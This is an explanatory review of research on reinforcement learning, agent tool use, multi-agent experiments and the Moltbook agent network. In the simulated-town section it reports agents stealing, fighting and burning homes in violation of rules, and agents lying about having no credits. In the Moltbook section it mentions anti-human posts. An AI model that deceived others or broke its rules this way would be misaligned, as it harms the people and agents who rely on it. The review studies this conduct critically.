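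Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one or a few attempts at each problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points when each had 128 attempts at each problem.

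An invented example with two problems shows how the lines can cross.

| | Problem A, one attempt | Problem B, one attempt | Average, one attempt | Average, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

A model given hundreds of attempts may guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest school mathematics problems that the models had solved in the GSM8K dataset. The base model had solved 25 of these problems, and for 24 of them at least one of its solutions contained correct reasoning. Lucky guesses were also unlikely on programming tasks, because a program had to pass every test.

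Yue and colleagues conclude that the starting model sets the limit on what current reinforcement learning can achieve. They found that distillation, in which a model trains on a stronger model's answers, could raise that limit. But according to the formula, if right answers earn more than wrong ones, ideal training never lowers the chance of a right answer on a problem it includes. Some of the narrowing must therefore come from imperfect training, or from changes learned on one problem carrying over badly to others, and better methods might avoid it.

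Pass@256 also measures something few users need. It counts a problem as solved if any of 256 answers is right, even if nobody can tell which one. A company using a model to move its payroll can't run the job 256 times and keep the best result. Raising the success rate from 1 to 60 per cent would make a large difference to that company, whether or not the skill was new.

The starting model also affects how much training can achieve. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi et al., 2025) identifies four useful habits: checking results, abandoning an approach that has failed, setting intermediate goals and working backwards from the desired answer. Models that already showed these habits improved more under reinforcement learning. Models that lacked them also made significant gains after a small amount of extra training on the habits. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), which applied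 reinforcement learning to a range of base models, reports that training fails when the problems are too hard for the starting model to explore. Developers can respond by supplying easier problems or examples of useful habits, so a base model's first results don't determine how much it can improve.

### Chains of steps and larger models

A multi-step skill can be new to a model even if the model could already do each step some of the time, because errors compound across steps. A model that gets each of five independent steps right 10 per cent of the time has only about a 0.3 per cent chance of completing the whole task at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256). If training on easier tasks raised each step to 90 per cent, the model would complete the task on the first attempt about 59 per cent of the time, which a user would see as a new ability.

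Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, looked for this effect in agents that search for information. Some questions required two searches in sequence, such as finding out who directed a film and then looking up the director's nationality. The team trained a model on 200 questions and allowed 64 attempts at each test question, with up to five rounds of searching. After training, the model solved 81 out of 100 two-stage questions at least once, up from 77. Training the model to imitate prepared search records for the same 200 questions reduced that number to 73.

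The gain of four comes from five newly solved questions and one newly failed. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22 per cent of the time. A question that a model solves in 1 per cent of attempts has a 53 per cent chance of going unsolved in 64 attempts, so the starting model may already have been able to solve some of the "new" questions. The contrast with imitation is stronger, with nine questions that only the reinforcement-trained model solved against one that only the imitating model solved. But the team built the imitating model's training records from the dataset's annotations, and more natural demonstrations might have worked better.

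Zhai and colleagues interpret the result as a real expansion of what the agent can do. But the mechanism they describe is closer to amplification, in which training shifted the model towards search strategies it already had, and most of the improvement came from how it used the retrieved text. Both descriptions can be true if old steps became reliable enough to combine.

Another reply to Yue and colleagues is that most experiments have been too small or too short. One of the programming models they tested had trained for 832 steps, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400. *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applied reinforcement learning to a base model with a trillion parameters, which learned more from each sample and reached higher scores than a model with 104 billion. The paper describes an early "discovery" phase that extends the range of problems the model can solve, followed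 by a longer "sharpening" phase in which it becomes more reliable within that range. It also reports that the model began to check its work and explore several approaches in parallel without human-written examples.

This is evidence against the idea that training can only narrow a model's range, but it doesn't show that the base model lacked the skills. Tang and colleagues report that reasoning tokens had very low probabilities in the base model, and the first phase of training had to raise them. A behaviour that goes from one in a million to near certainty can look like a new skill even if training only made an old one more frequent. The developers also shaped the model's style. They first trained it with an objective that favoured long answers, then collected the shortest correct ones, had the model cut redundant passages, and retrained the base model on the result.

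### Discovering tools and deciding to use them

Zhai and colleagues list ReTool, a 2025 system, among agents trained with reinforcement learning. Its developers reported that the model learned to correct its own code, which is a counterpart to the "aha moment" for tool use. To know whether training created this skill, we would need to count how often the starting model corrected its code after a failure. It may well have done so sometimes, since programmers' forums are full of error messages followed by repaired code.

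An agent can also be good at using tools without being inclined to look for them. In *LOMEKWI*, Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu (2026) separated these abilities with a game about opening locked doors. An agent could search for keys one at a time or combine two particular objects into a machine that produced any key it needed. They write the chance of success as S = C × R × E + G. C ("curiosity") is the chance of gathering the right parts, R ("recognition") is the chance of building the machine once the agent has them, and E ("efficiency") is the chance of winning once it is built. G is the chance of winning without the machine.

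Larger models generally won more often, but didn't always build the machine more often. Claude Opus built it less often than the smaller Claude Haiku, and the difference was in R. In a second experiment, models had to do long division and were given several unlabelled tools, one of which counted as giving the answer. Qwen3.5 found that tool in 29 per cent of cases with 2 billion parameters and in 2 per cent with 27 billion. Its overall success rate still rose from 46 to 88 per cent, because the larger model usually did the division itself.

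Ignoring unlabelled tools is sensible for a model that can do the calculation itself, but it hurt Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, which solved none of the problems without a tool and found the useful one only 6 per cent of the time. When Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues told it that one of the tools would work, without saying which, it found that tool 85 per cent of the time. The model could search for a tool but seldom did so unprompted. These experiments compared models of different sizes, so they don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

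Models often misjudge whether to use a tool, even a labelled calculator. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) had four models answer each question ten times without tools, and counted a tool as necessary for a question if the model failed at least once. They then made a tool available. The models called it when they didn't need it, or failed to call it when they did, in 26.5 to 54.0 per cent of arithmetic questions and 30.8 to 41.8 per cent of factual ones. Qwen3-8B mostly overused the calculator, while Llama-3.2-3B mostly underused it.

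The team also trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal activity whether it needed the tool. In most of the errors made by the two models they traced in detail, the classifier had predicted correctly but the model had acted otherwise. The team calls this a gap between knowing and doing, but "knowing" here means only that a classifier could extract the information, which it did less well on factual questions than on arithmetic. When the team used the classifier to force or block tool calls in Qwen3-8B, wrong choices on new arithmetic questions fell from 42 to 9 per cent. This improvement came from matching tool calls more closely to information the model already contained, without adding a new skill.

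## Laboratory experiments with groups of agents

### The naming game

Researchers use an exercise called the naming game to study how people settle on conventions, such as shaking hands, without anyone being in charge. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had language models play it in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025). A typical group had 24 agents, all running the same model. At each step, the software picked two agents at random and asked each to choose from the same ten letters without seeing the other's choice. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't.

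Each agent's prompt included its last five games, with the letters both players had chosen and the points the agent had won or lost. The prompt described a two-player game without mentioning a larger group, and no agent was rewarded for group-wide agreement. Even so, with each of the four models (Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Meta's Llama), the agents all ended up choosing the same letter, which varied between runs. Groups of 200 agents and groups choosing from 26 letters also reached agreement.

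In tests with only two letters, Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents repeated their letter in the second game 99.4 per cent of the time if the first game had been a success, and switched 97.3 per cent of the time if it had been a failure. These two habits can't produce agreement on their own, because when one agent plays Q and the other plays M, both switch and the group has as many Qs and Ms as before. Agreement has to come from the exceptions and from what agents do when they remember more than one game.

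Some letters became the convention more often than others, even when the model showed no initial preference for them. Llama 3.1 chose M in 50.8 per cent of 10,000 first moves, which is consistent with having no preference. The imbalance appeared after two failures. An agent that had played M and then Q chose M next 85 per cent of the time, while an agent that had played Q and then M chose Q only 45 per cent of the time. A model that treated the letters alike would have produced equal percentages. By the third game, agents chose M about 56 per cent of the time, and its lead grew because it appeared in more of the successful games.

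Flint Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias because tests of isolated agents don't reveal it, but those tests used agents with an empty memory. The researchers traced the bias by looking at how a single agent responded to different histories. The preference was therefore already in the model, and interaction supplied the histories that brought it out. A safety test that looked only at an agent's first answer would still miss the bias.

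The researchers also took groups that had already agreed on a letter and introduced agents that always used the other one. The proportion needed to convert everyone depended on the model and the letter. It ranged from 2 per cent in Llama 3 groups (one agent out of 48) to 67 per cent in Llama 2 groups (16 out of 24, a majority). Experiments with people had suggested a threshold of about 25 per cent. The comparison between models is rough, because the Llama 3 agents remembered only three games and the researchers didn't use the same time limit for every model. Llama 3.1 groups that had settled on the weaker letter switched to the stronger one without any agents of this kind.

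Baronchelli said that AI "negotiates, aligns, and sometimes disagrees over shared behaviours, just like us" in *Groups AI agents spontaneously form own social norms without human help*, the announcement of the study by his university, City St George's. The agents in the experiment could not negotiate, because they could communicate only by choosing a letter.

### Whether the models already knew the game

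Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, made two objections. They found that the game's code cuts an agent's list of candidate names down to the matching one after a success, and they considered it trivial that the agent then picks that name again. Their more general objection is that the models' training data probably included research on games like this one, so the agents may have been reproducing published results.

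Barrie and Törnberg showed the rules of the game to 14 models and asked each of them ten times whether the set-up resembled a known theory, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would end. Most models recognised a coordination game and said that a player should repeat a successful choice. They were worse at predicting that everyone would converge, though many did. Barrie and Törnberg conclude that an observer can't tell a group forming a convention from a group acting out what it has read. They doubt that disguising the game with unusual symbols would help, because its structure would still be recognisable. They also point out that experiments with people have a similar problem, since economics students are more likely than others to reach the textbook outcome in such games.

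In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, the original team (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) argued that the rule about matching names is a standard part of the naming game and affects only what a pair does. Different pairs can settle on different letters, and an agent that sticks to its own pair's letter may make wider agreement harder.

On data leakage, the researchers noticed that the models' answers described a game with one partner. When asked directly, every model they tested gave the same description every time. A model that followed its own advice would keep the first letter that worked, and the group would stay divided. Memorising how the game ends also wouldn't explain why a group gives up an established letter when a few committed agents oppose it, or why the Llama 3.1 groups switched by themselves.

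This reply is a good answer to the objection that the agents knew how the game should end and played along. It works less well against a weaker objection, that training taught each model to repeat what works and the group's agreement followed from that. But the weaker objection hardly threatens the claim that agreement arose from interaction. The team also ran a minimal mathematical model of the game, with no language or training data, and it reached agreement in much the same way. The experiment therefore reveals little that is specific to language models, apart from which letters they favour and how easily they abandon them. Data leakage would be a bigger problem in studies that use agents as stand-ins for human societies, because a model that repeated published findings would appear to confirm them.

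### Measuring whether a group is more than its members

La Malfa and colleagues complained that few studies of emergence in groups define a way to measure it. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, proposes a measure based on information theory and tries it on a guessing game. Ten agents each name a whole number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents don't see one another's guesses or know how many agents are playing. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

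The game is hard because agents that all react in the same way overshoot. If the target is 250 and ten agents each guess 20, the total is 200. If all ten then add 10, the total rises to 300. The group would have hit the target if just five agents had added 10, but no agent can see what the others are doing.

Riedl's measure starts from mutual information, written I(X; Y), which is the amount by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. Two sources can be informative only in combination. Imagine a lamp that lights when two tossed coins match. Seeing one coin tells you nothing about the lamp, and seeing both tells you everything. Information of this kind is called synergy, while information that either source would provide alone is called redundancy. For agents i and j, Riedl divides up what their current guesses predict about their next ones:

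I(Xᵢ, Xⱼ; T) = Uᵢ + Uⱼ + R + S

T is the pair's next guesses, Uᵢ and Uⱼ are what only one of the agents reveals, R is redundancy and S is synergy. Another test applies to the whole group:

I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

Here V is the group's total error and Xₖ is how far agent k's guess is from an equal share of the target. The result is positive if the group's current error gives more information about its next error than the members' guesses do, counted separately and added up. Information that several agents share is subtracted once for each of them, so a group whose members behave alike can score below zero even if it also has some synergy. To guard against chance results, Riedl compared each result with those from data in which he had shuffled the guesses.

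He ran 200 groups under each of three conditions, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Some agents received only the rules. Others also received a persona, with details such as an occupation and personality. The rest received a persona and an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

Both tests found synergy on average in all three conditions, but this evidence comes from pooling the groups. On the whole-group test, only about 3.5 per cent of the groups had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the 5 per cent expected by chance, so the test can't show which groups had synergy. The statistical evidence was also strongest for the agents given only the rules, whose behaviour was poorly coordinated.

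In a further test, three agents' guesses together predicted the group's next error only in the groups instructed to think about others. Even there, the three agents' guesses predicted the error no better than those of the best two, which suggests that the instruction mainly brought agents into line. Agents in these groups also took on more distinct and consistent roles. Riedl concludes that prompts can turn a collection of agents into an integrated group. This is a finding about prompt design, and it is weak evidence that such groups organise themselves.

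The three conditions didn't differ significantly in how often groups found the target. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own, but groups with more of both did better. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3 gave broadly similar results, although some Qwen3 agents got stuck reasoning about one another indefinitely. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters mostly kept overshooting.

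Riedl does not claim that groups play this game better than a single agent, and they probably don't. In his preliminary tests, each extra member cut the odds of success by about 8 per cent, so a group of 15 had roughly 37 per cent of the odds of a group of three. A single agent that controlled the whole total could halve the range of possible answers each time. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) cites Riedl's experiment in arguing that researchers should base claims of emergence on such measures. Using them is better than reporting whatever looks interesting, but a group can score well on them and still be bad at its task.

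### Simulated towns

Some researchers place agents in a simulated environment. The template for this work is *Generative Agents* (2023), in which Park and colleagues built a simulated society. Its characters kept a record of events, rated each event by importance and periodically drew conclusions from the record. They became known for coordinating a Valentine's Day party.

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger town that ran for 15 days. The researchers, who work at the company Emergence AI, set up five copies of it with ten agents each. Four of the copies each used a different model for all their agents, and the fifth mixed the four models. The agents could visit more than 40 places and had over 120 tools, which they used to publish blogs and to propose and vote on laws. They needed credits to recharge their energy, and an agent whose energy ran out died.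 The rules prohibited theft, violence and arson, but the agents had working tools for committing them.

| World | Agents alive after 15 days | Share of actions that were crimes | Lies confirmed from the records | Articles added to the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0% | 18 | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 5.3% | 5 | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 4.6% | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0.4% | 0 | 0 |
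| Mixed | 3 | 0.04% to 4.2%, depending on the model | 12 | 15 |

The Grok agents all died within four days. They fought and stole from the first day, but an agent could die only by running out of energy or by a vote, so the fighting didn't kill them directly. Theft may have contributed by taking the credits they needed to recharge. The GPT-5-mini agents cast no votes, so they must have run out of energy.

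Akkil and colleagues say they ran each configuration "several times" with consistent overall outcomes, but they don't say how many times, and their figures come from one run per world. They chose cheap, fast models over the vendors' best ones and say the results shouldn't be read as a ranking.

Some of the paper's labels for the worlds are also generous. It describes the Claude world as having stable deliberative government, but the agents there cast 98 per cent of their votes in favour of proposals, and the paper's own scale counts anything above 85 per cent as rubber-stamping. A proposal passed automatically once six agents besides its author had backed it, and proposals received an average of 5.7 votes, so voting may often have ended before opponents took part. The paper labels the GPT-5-mini world "dysfunction without governance", though that label is meant for a population that is still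 intact.

The Claude agents committed no crimes but told the most confirmed lies. Typically, an agent told several others that it had no credits and was about to shut down, although the records showed that it had credits left. However, the Claude agents had 15 days to tell these lies, while the Grok agents had about four. The Grok agents told four confirmed lies, which is a similar daily rate.

The instructions account for some of the bad behaviour. Every prompt listed punching and intimidation among the ways to gain influence, though it also described violence as criminal. The "conflict mediator" was told to create conflict, including through physical confrontations, and the "intel specialist" was told to take what it could. In the Grok world, the intel specialist threw the first recorded punch and hit the conflict mediator. All five worlds had the same prompts, so the differences between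 them still suggest that the models responded differently to the same provocation, but they don't show that agents turn violent without being provoked.

The instructions also help explain some of the constructive behaviour. Akkil and colleagues highlight a Claude agent in the mixed world that built a monument to dead agents and published a statistical analysis citing four earlier papers from the town, one of them by the other Claude agent. But agents were told in their prompt that scientific exploration was the richest calling in the town, and they were rewarded for writing blogs. This agent also had the role of preserving the town's shared history.

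The study's main claim about groups is that an agent's conduct depends on its neighbours. One Claude agent broke no rules in 1,826 actions in the all-Claude world. In the mixed world it committed three violations in 4,122 actions, all against a Gemini agent that had twice burned down the Claude agent's home. Retaliation is a plausible explanation, but there are too few violations to show that the agent's conduct changed. If its true rate had been three in 4,122 in both worlds, and its violations were independent, it would have had about a 26 per cent chance of committing none in 1,826 actions.

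The rate for Grok agents changed more, falling from 4.6 per cent of actions in their own world to 0.4 per cent in the mixed one. However, only three of the ten roles in the mixed world ran on Grok, and the conflict mediator wasn't one of them.

Akkil and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely on a model's training to prevent harmful actions, and should have software check each tool call and block any that fail a condition. Emergence AI develops agent systems, so it stands to gain if customers decide they need this protection. The advice may be sound anyway, since a blocked tool can't do damage. But the experiment didn't compare crime in towns with and without such blocks, because the researchers left the criminal tools available to see which agents would use them.

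These agents had no specific task, but they did have needs, roles and civic duties. Stefan Szeider removed those too in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025), which ran single agents with a memory in a continuous loop without a task. The agents took on projects of their own, investigated how their own reasoning worked, or theorised about their own nature. Some models did the same kind of thing in every run, which suggests that training had given them particular habits. The loop kept running the model and the model had to write something, so the results don't show that the agents wanted to do these things.

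### Whether groups do better than one agent

Developers usually build groups of agents hoping to get more done. The fairest way to test this is to compare a group with a single agent that has the same resources. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports this comparison for 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement of agents, with the same tools, prompts and computing budget. It used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, including ones for web research, financial analysis, planning in a game and software repair.

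Researchers compared a single agent with four kinds of group. In an independent group, agents worked separately and software combined their answers. In a centralised group, one agent directed the others and checked their work. In a decentralised group, agents exchanged messages directly. A hybrid group combined direct messages with central control.

| Type of task | Change compared with a single agent |
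|---|---|
| Financial analysis, centralised group | +80.8% |
| Web research, decentralised group | +9.2% |
| Planning in a game, all kinds of group | −39% to −70% |

These changes are relative to a single agent's score. If a single agent solved 40 problems out of 100, a gain of 80.8 per cent would mean about 72, and a loss of 70 per cent would mean 12. Agents could split the financial questions into parts and work on them separately. In the planning game, each step depended on earlier ones, and agents had to keep one another informed through messages that left things out. Because the token budget was fixed, every message also left the group fewer tokens for the problem itself.

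Mistakes spread much less when agents' work was checked. By Kim and colleagues' measure, independent groups amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised groups 4.4 times. Adding agents also tended to make results worse once a single agent could already solve more than about 45 per cent of a task's problems. This is a tendency, since their statistical model explains only about 37 per cent of the variation in performance. The model was better at predicting which arrangement would work best, and was right for 87 per cent of the configurations held back for testing.

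The right way to test whether interaction helps is to give the group and the single agent the same token budget, but companies don't always do this. Anthropic has reported that its multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. If a group beats one agent after using several times as many tokens, the result may only show that more attempts produce more successes.

Voting can make a group of agents more accurate than a single agent, even if they never interact. If five agents each have an 80 per cent chance of being right, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 94 per cent of the time. If each has only a 40 per cent chance, and those that are wrong all give the same answer, the majority will be right about 32 per cent of the time. Copies of one model often make the same mistakes, so real gains are likely to be smaller than in the first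 example. One agent could also answer five times and take the most common answer. Kim and colleagues cite research by Smit and others which found that debates between agents don't reliably beat that simpler method.

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, read records of unsuccessful runs and sorted the failures into 14 types. These cover faults in the system's design, breakdowns between agents, and poor checking of the result. People classifying the same runs agreed closely, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. A catalogue of failures can help developers fix their systems, but it can't show that a single agent would have succeeded where the group failed.

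Groups can also do worse than their most capable member would alone, as Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) report of teams left to organise themselves in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*. Better models may not solve this, because they also raise the standard a group has to beat. Kim and colleagues cite work by Gao and others in which the benefit of several agents shrank as the underlying models improved, and the strongest models often outperformed teams. If that continues, groups will be most useful on tasks that can be split into parts and that a single agent still usually fails.

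## Observation of Moltbook, a social network for agents

Moltbook gave agents a place to interact without a researcher setting the rules. Matt Schlicht launched it in late January 2026, reportedly with code written by his own agent. It resembles the forum Reddit, except that only agents are supposed to post, comment and vote. Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, a free scaffold that people install on their own computers and connect to a model they choose.

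OpenClaw runs an agent on a schedule, called a heartbeat, and loads files describing the agent's personality and past. Moltbook instructed agents to wait at least four hours between visits and suggested subjects, such as something they had helped "your human" with. On each visit, the agent read the feed and decided whether to post. Its owner could influence its posts by writing the personality file or telling it what to post. Anyone with the agent's key could also bypass the model and post their own text. Researchers at the security company Wiz found the site's database unprotected and learned from it that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed to have.

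Within days of Moltbook's launch, agents seemed to have founded a lobster-themed religion called Crustafarianism, claimed to be conscious, invented secret languages and declared war on humanity. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity." Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several widely shared screenshots were linked to human marketing accounts or showed posts that didn't exist.

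The famous posts were also unusual. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) searched 137,485 posts for keywords and counted 13,644 as pro-human and 646 as anti-human. The main Crustafarian community had 51 subscribers. The highest-scoring post, "NUCLEAR WAR", had 730,718 upvotes, or about 27 for every agent in the dataset. Another post had published code to exploit a flaw in the voting system, so the scores are poor evidence of what agents liked.

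### Using timing to detect owners

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate posts that people had prompted from posts that agents made on their own. An agent on a schedule should post at regular intervals, while an owner's instructions would arrive at irregular times. Li scored each agent with at least five posts by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours give a score of about 0.2, while gaps of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 12 and 7.5 hours, which have the same average, give a score of more than 1.2. Li took scores below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and scores above 1 as a sign of human prompting.

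Only 9,838 of the 55,932 agents had posted enough to classify. Of these, 15.3 per cent looked autonomous, 54.8 per cent looked human-prompted and the rest fell in between. Li then looked for the first post on each of six famous subjects. Irregular agents started the posts about consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency, and an agent that scored 0.88 started the anti-human posts. Li couldn't classify the agents that started the other two, secret languages and talk of "my human".

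Li emphasises that no famous subject began with a clearly autonomous agent. But if 15.3 per cent of agents are autonomous, a random sample of four will include none about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51).

Irregular timing can have other causes. Lewis (2026) points out in *Autoreflection* that an agent may wake when another agent mentions it, decide not to post, or stop because its owner's laptop is off. An agent that posted automatically every hour, but only from nine to five, would score about 1.8. Conversely, an owner could write an advertisement and have a script post it every four hours, which would look autonomous. The score measures how regular the posting was, which is only loosely related to who chose the content.

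Li's first example of a post about consciousness illustrates the problem. The post discussed error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. Li thought it was sophisticated enough to suggest careful human writing, but language models easily produce such text. An agent called Dominus appears to have written it. Lewis found that on the same night Dominus posted a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one. A person could not have typed the comment that quickly, though the owner may still have chosen the subject.

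Li also checked the timing score against promotional language and the kind of Twitter account that owned the agent, and found no relation to either. Li concludes that these are separate aspects of human influence, but the result also means that neither check confirmed the timing method, so the main evidence for it had to come from an accident.

### The shutdown

After the security breach, Moltbook went offline and reset every agent's key, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li treated this as a natural experiment, reasoning that topics that depended on people's efforts should fade after the restart, while topics that agents raised themselves should persist.

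| Subject | Share before | Share after | Fall | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostility to humans | 0.43% | 0.06% | 7.22-fold | Probably started by people |
| "My human" | 17.2% | 4.4% | 3.93-fold | Suggested by the platform |
| Crustafarianism | 0.51% | 0.18% | 2.88-fold | Probably started by people |
| Consciousness | 10.2% | 4.0% | 2.53-fold | Probably started by people |
| Cryptocurrency | not given | not given | 2.48-fold | Probably started by people |
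| Secret languages | 0.75% | 0.48% | 1.55-fold | Mixed |

These falls are consistent with human authorship, but they're weak evidence for it. "My human" had the second-largest fall, yet Li attributes that to a disruption of the platform's automated suggestions, because the phrase came from Moltbook's instructions. If automated posting can fall almost fourfold, a large fall doesn't show that people wrote the posts. Li also classifies any subject that fell more than twofold as probably started by people, unless it matched the platform's suggestions. Anti-human content was classified this way, so its fall isn't independent evidence that people started it.

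The reset affected autonomous agents too, since they also needed someone to reconnect them. Of the 629 agents that Li classified as autonomous in the first part of the study, 474 posted nothing in the later part. Anything they had been discussing would have declined even if no person had ever prompted it. Some subjects would probably have faded anyway as the novelty wore off. The mix of content also changed, with promotional content rising from 20.1 to 28.0 per cent of posts. Li had no comparable site without a shutdown, and so could not show how much of the decline would have happened regardless.

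The account of the restart is also inconsistent. Li writes that human-prompted agents returned first, citing the irregular timing of 87.7 per cent of those posting in the first six hours, but elsewhere that autonomous agents resumed before their owners re-engaged. The outage supposedly lasted 44 hours and ended on 3 February, which fits a start on 1 February but not the 31 January start that Li used to divide the data. A separate dataset shows 19,753 agents active on 2 February, when the site should have been offline whichever start date is correct.

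The gap between the 7.22-fold and 1.55-fold falls suggests that anti-human content was more fragile than talk of secret languages. But a few prolific accounts that never reconnected could explain the gap, whether humans or agents wrote their posts. Following the same agents across the shutdown would be a better test, and records of what owners had typed would be better still. Li acknowledges having no posts known to be human-prompted or autonomous with which to check the method.

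The spam shows stronger evidence of human control. Four accounts wrote 32.4 per cent of the comments Li collected in the first part of the study, almost all of them on 5 February. When several of the four commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, which suggests one operator running a script. Zhang and colleagues found one cryptocurrency message posted 2,411 times under 136 names. They also found that activity peaked during North American and European business hours.

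### Replies without much influence

Even if every post had come from an agent acting alone, Moltbook would have been an unusual social network, because its agents rarely held conversations. Zhang and colleagues found that, among pairs of agents in which at least one had replied to the other, only 4.1 per cent had replies in both directions. They also found that 88.8 per cent of comments responded to a post instead of another comment. Half of all posts that received comments got the first within about 16 seconds, but long exchanges hardly ever followed. *The Moltbook Illusion* reports an even lower rate of reciprocity, 1.09 per cent, compared with 20 to 30 per cent in typical human networks.

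Some of these figures depend on the data collected. Zhang and colleagues found no thread more than four levels deep, whereas *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) reports threads of up to 31 levels in a collection with 2.2 million comments. Even in that collection, the vast majority of comments were direct replies to posts, compared with roughly 60 per cent on Reddit.

Ting et al. (2026), in *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis*, argue that comparisons with human networks aren't very useful because agents have different motivations and ways of communicating. That is a reasonable objection to calling low reciprocity a failure. An agent might learn a great deal from posts it never answers, so researchers also need to check whether reading and commenting change what agents write.

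Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tested this on 290,251 posts and 1.8 million comments. They used software that turns each post into a vector, a list of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. For every agent with at least ten posts, they averaged the vectors of the earlier half and the later half and computed

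D = 1 − cos(early average, late average),

which is 0 if the two averages point the same way and grows as they diverge. Most agents changed only modestly. Those that did change moved in different directions, and they were as likely to move away from the site's average post as towards it.

They next tested whether agents learned from votes. They took ten consecutive posts by an agent, picked the three with the highest scores and the three with the lowest, and looked at the agent's next ten posts. An agent learning from votes should have moved towards its popular posts and away from its unpopular ones. On average, agents did neither, and the results looked the same when the researchers shuffled the scores at random. They also compared an agent's 20 posts before it commented on a post with its 20 posts afterwards. The later posts were no closer in meaning than the earlier ones to the post it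 had commented on.

Li and colleagues looked for leaders using PageRank, which ranks an account highly if it gets attention from other highly ranked accounts. The top accounts changed from day to day. The team also published 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential users or notable posts. Only 15 received comments, and only one received recommendations that referred to real accounts or posts, but those recommendations conflicted with one another.

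These tests are good evidence that Moltbook's agents were not converging on a common culture, at least in the site's first twelve days. They are weaker evidence about typical agents. Authors in the dataset wrote 7.5 posts on average, far fewer than the 40 needed for the test of commenting. The recommendation posts may also have been unusual, because only a third of them received comments, compared with 81 per cent of posts across the site. The vote test relied on scores that people could manipulate. Brach and colleagues, reviewing earlier studies, mention a contrary finding that agents shifted their content towards what had been upvoted.

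### An idea that spread anyway

Lewis, a philosopher, accepts that exchanges on Moltbook were fewer and flatter than human ones, but thinks counting replies misses another kind of influence. *Autoreflection* uses the same dataset as Li and colleagues to examine how agents read and reuse descriptions of themselves. Lewis calls a system autoreflective, whether or not it is conscious, if it recognises that an environment acts on it, describes its own construction or limits, draws conclusions about its state from those descriptions, and uses those conclusions in how it operates.

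Lewis looked for agents whose timing ruled out a person typing. One of them, eudaemon_0, posted comments of 704 and 763 characters within a thousandth of a second of each other. Another, void_watcher, posted distinct replies to three other agents within about a second, roughly three minutes after they had commented. This is convincing evidence that software wrote and sent the comments, but the agents' owners could still have told them what to discuss.

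The most interesting case is the spread of the term *isnād*, the chain of narrators that Islamic scholars use to judge whether a saying of the Prophet is authentic. An agent called AI-Noon, whose owner had built Islamic traditions into its configuration, explained the idea on 29 January. eudaemon_0 applied it to computer security, as a way to check who had written and reviewed the add-ons that agents install. Other agents then used the word in 4,618 posts and comments. Of these, 1,431 named eudaemon_0 and only 34 named AI-Noon, while 69 per cent named neither.

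This looks like a group-level pattern, even though a person supplied the original idea. It is also compatible with the negative results from Li and colleagues, because the 4,618 items make up about 0.2 per cent of the dataset, and an agent could borrow one word without noticeably changing the average meaning of its next 20 posts. But Lewis counted mentions, which include comments by agents that may only have been answering a post about *isnād*. Showing that the idea changed behaviour would require evidence that agents began checking their add-ons differently.

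The fourth criterion, incorporation, is the hardest to verify from public posts. Because eudaemon_0 kept using AI-Noon's vocabulary across sessions, Lewis infers that it had saved the words to its memory files. Lewis had no access to those files, and allows that the agent could have picked the words up again from its own public posts. The scaffold may also partly explain the reflective tone. When Lewis looked at OpenClaw's default personality file a few months later, it began, "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone."

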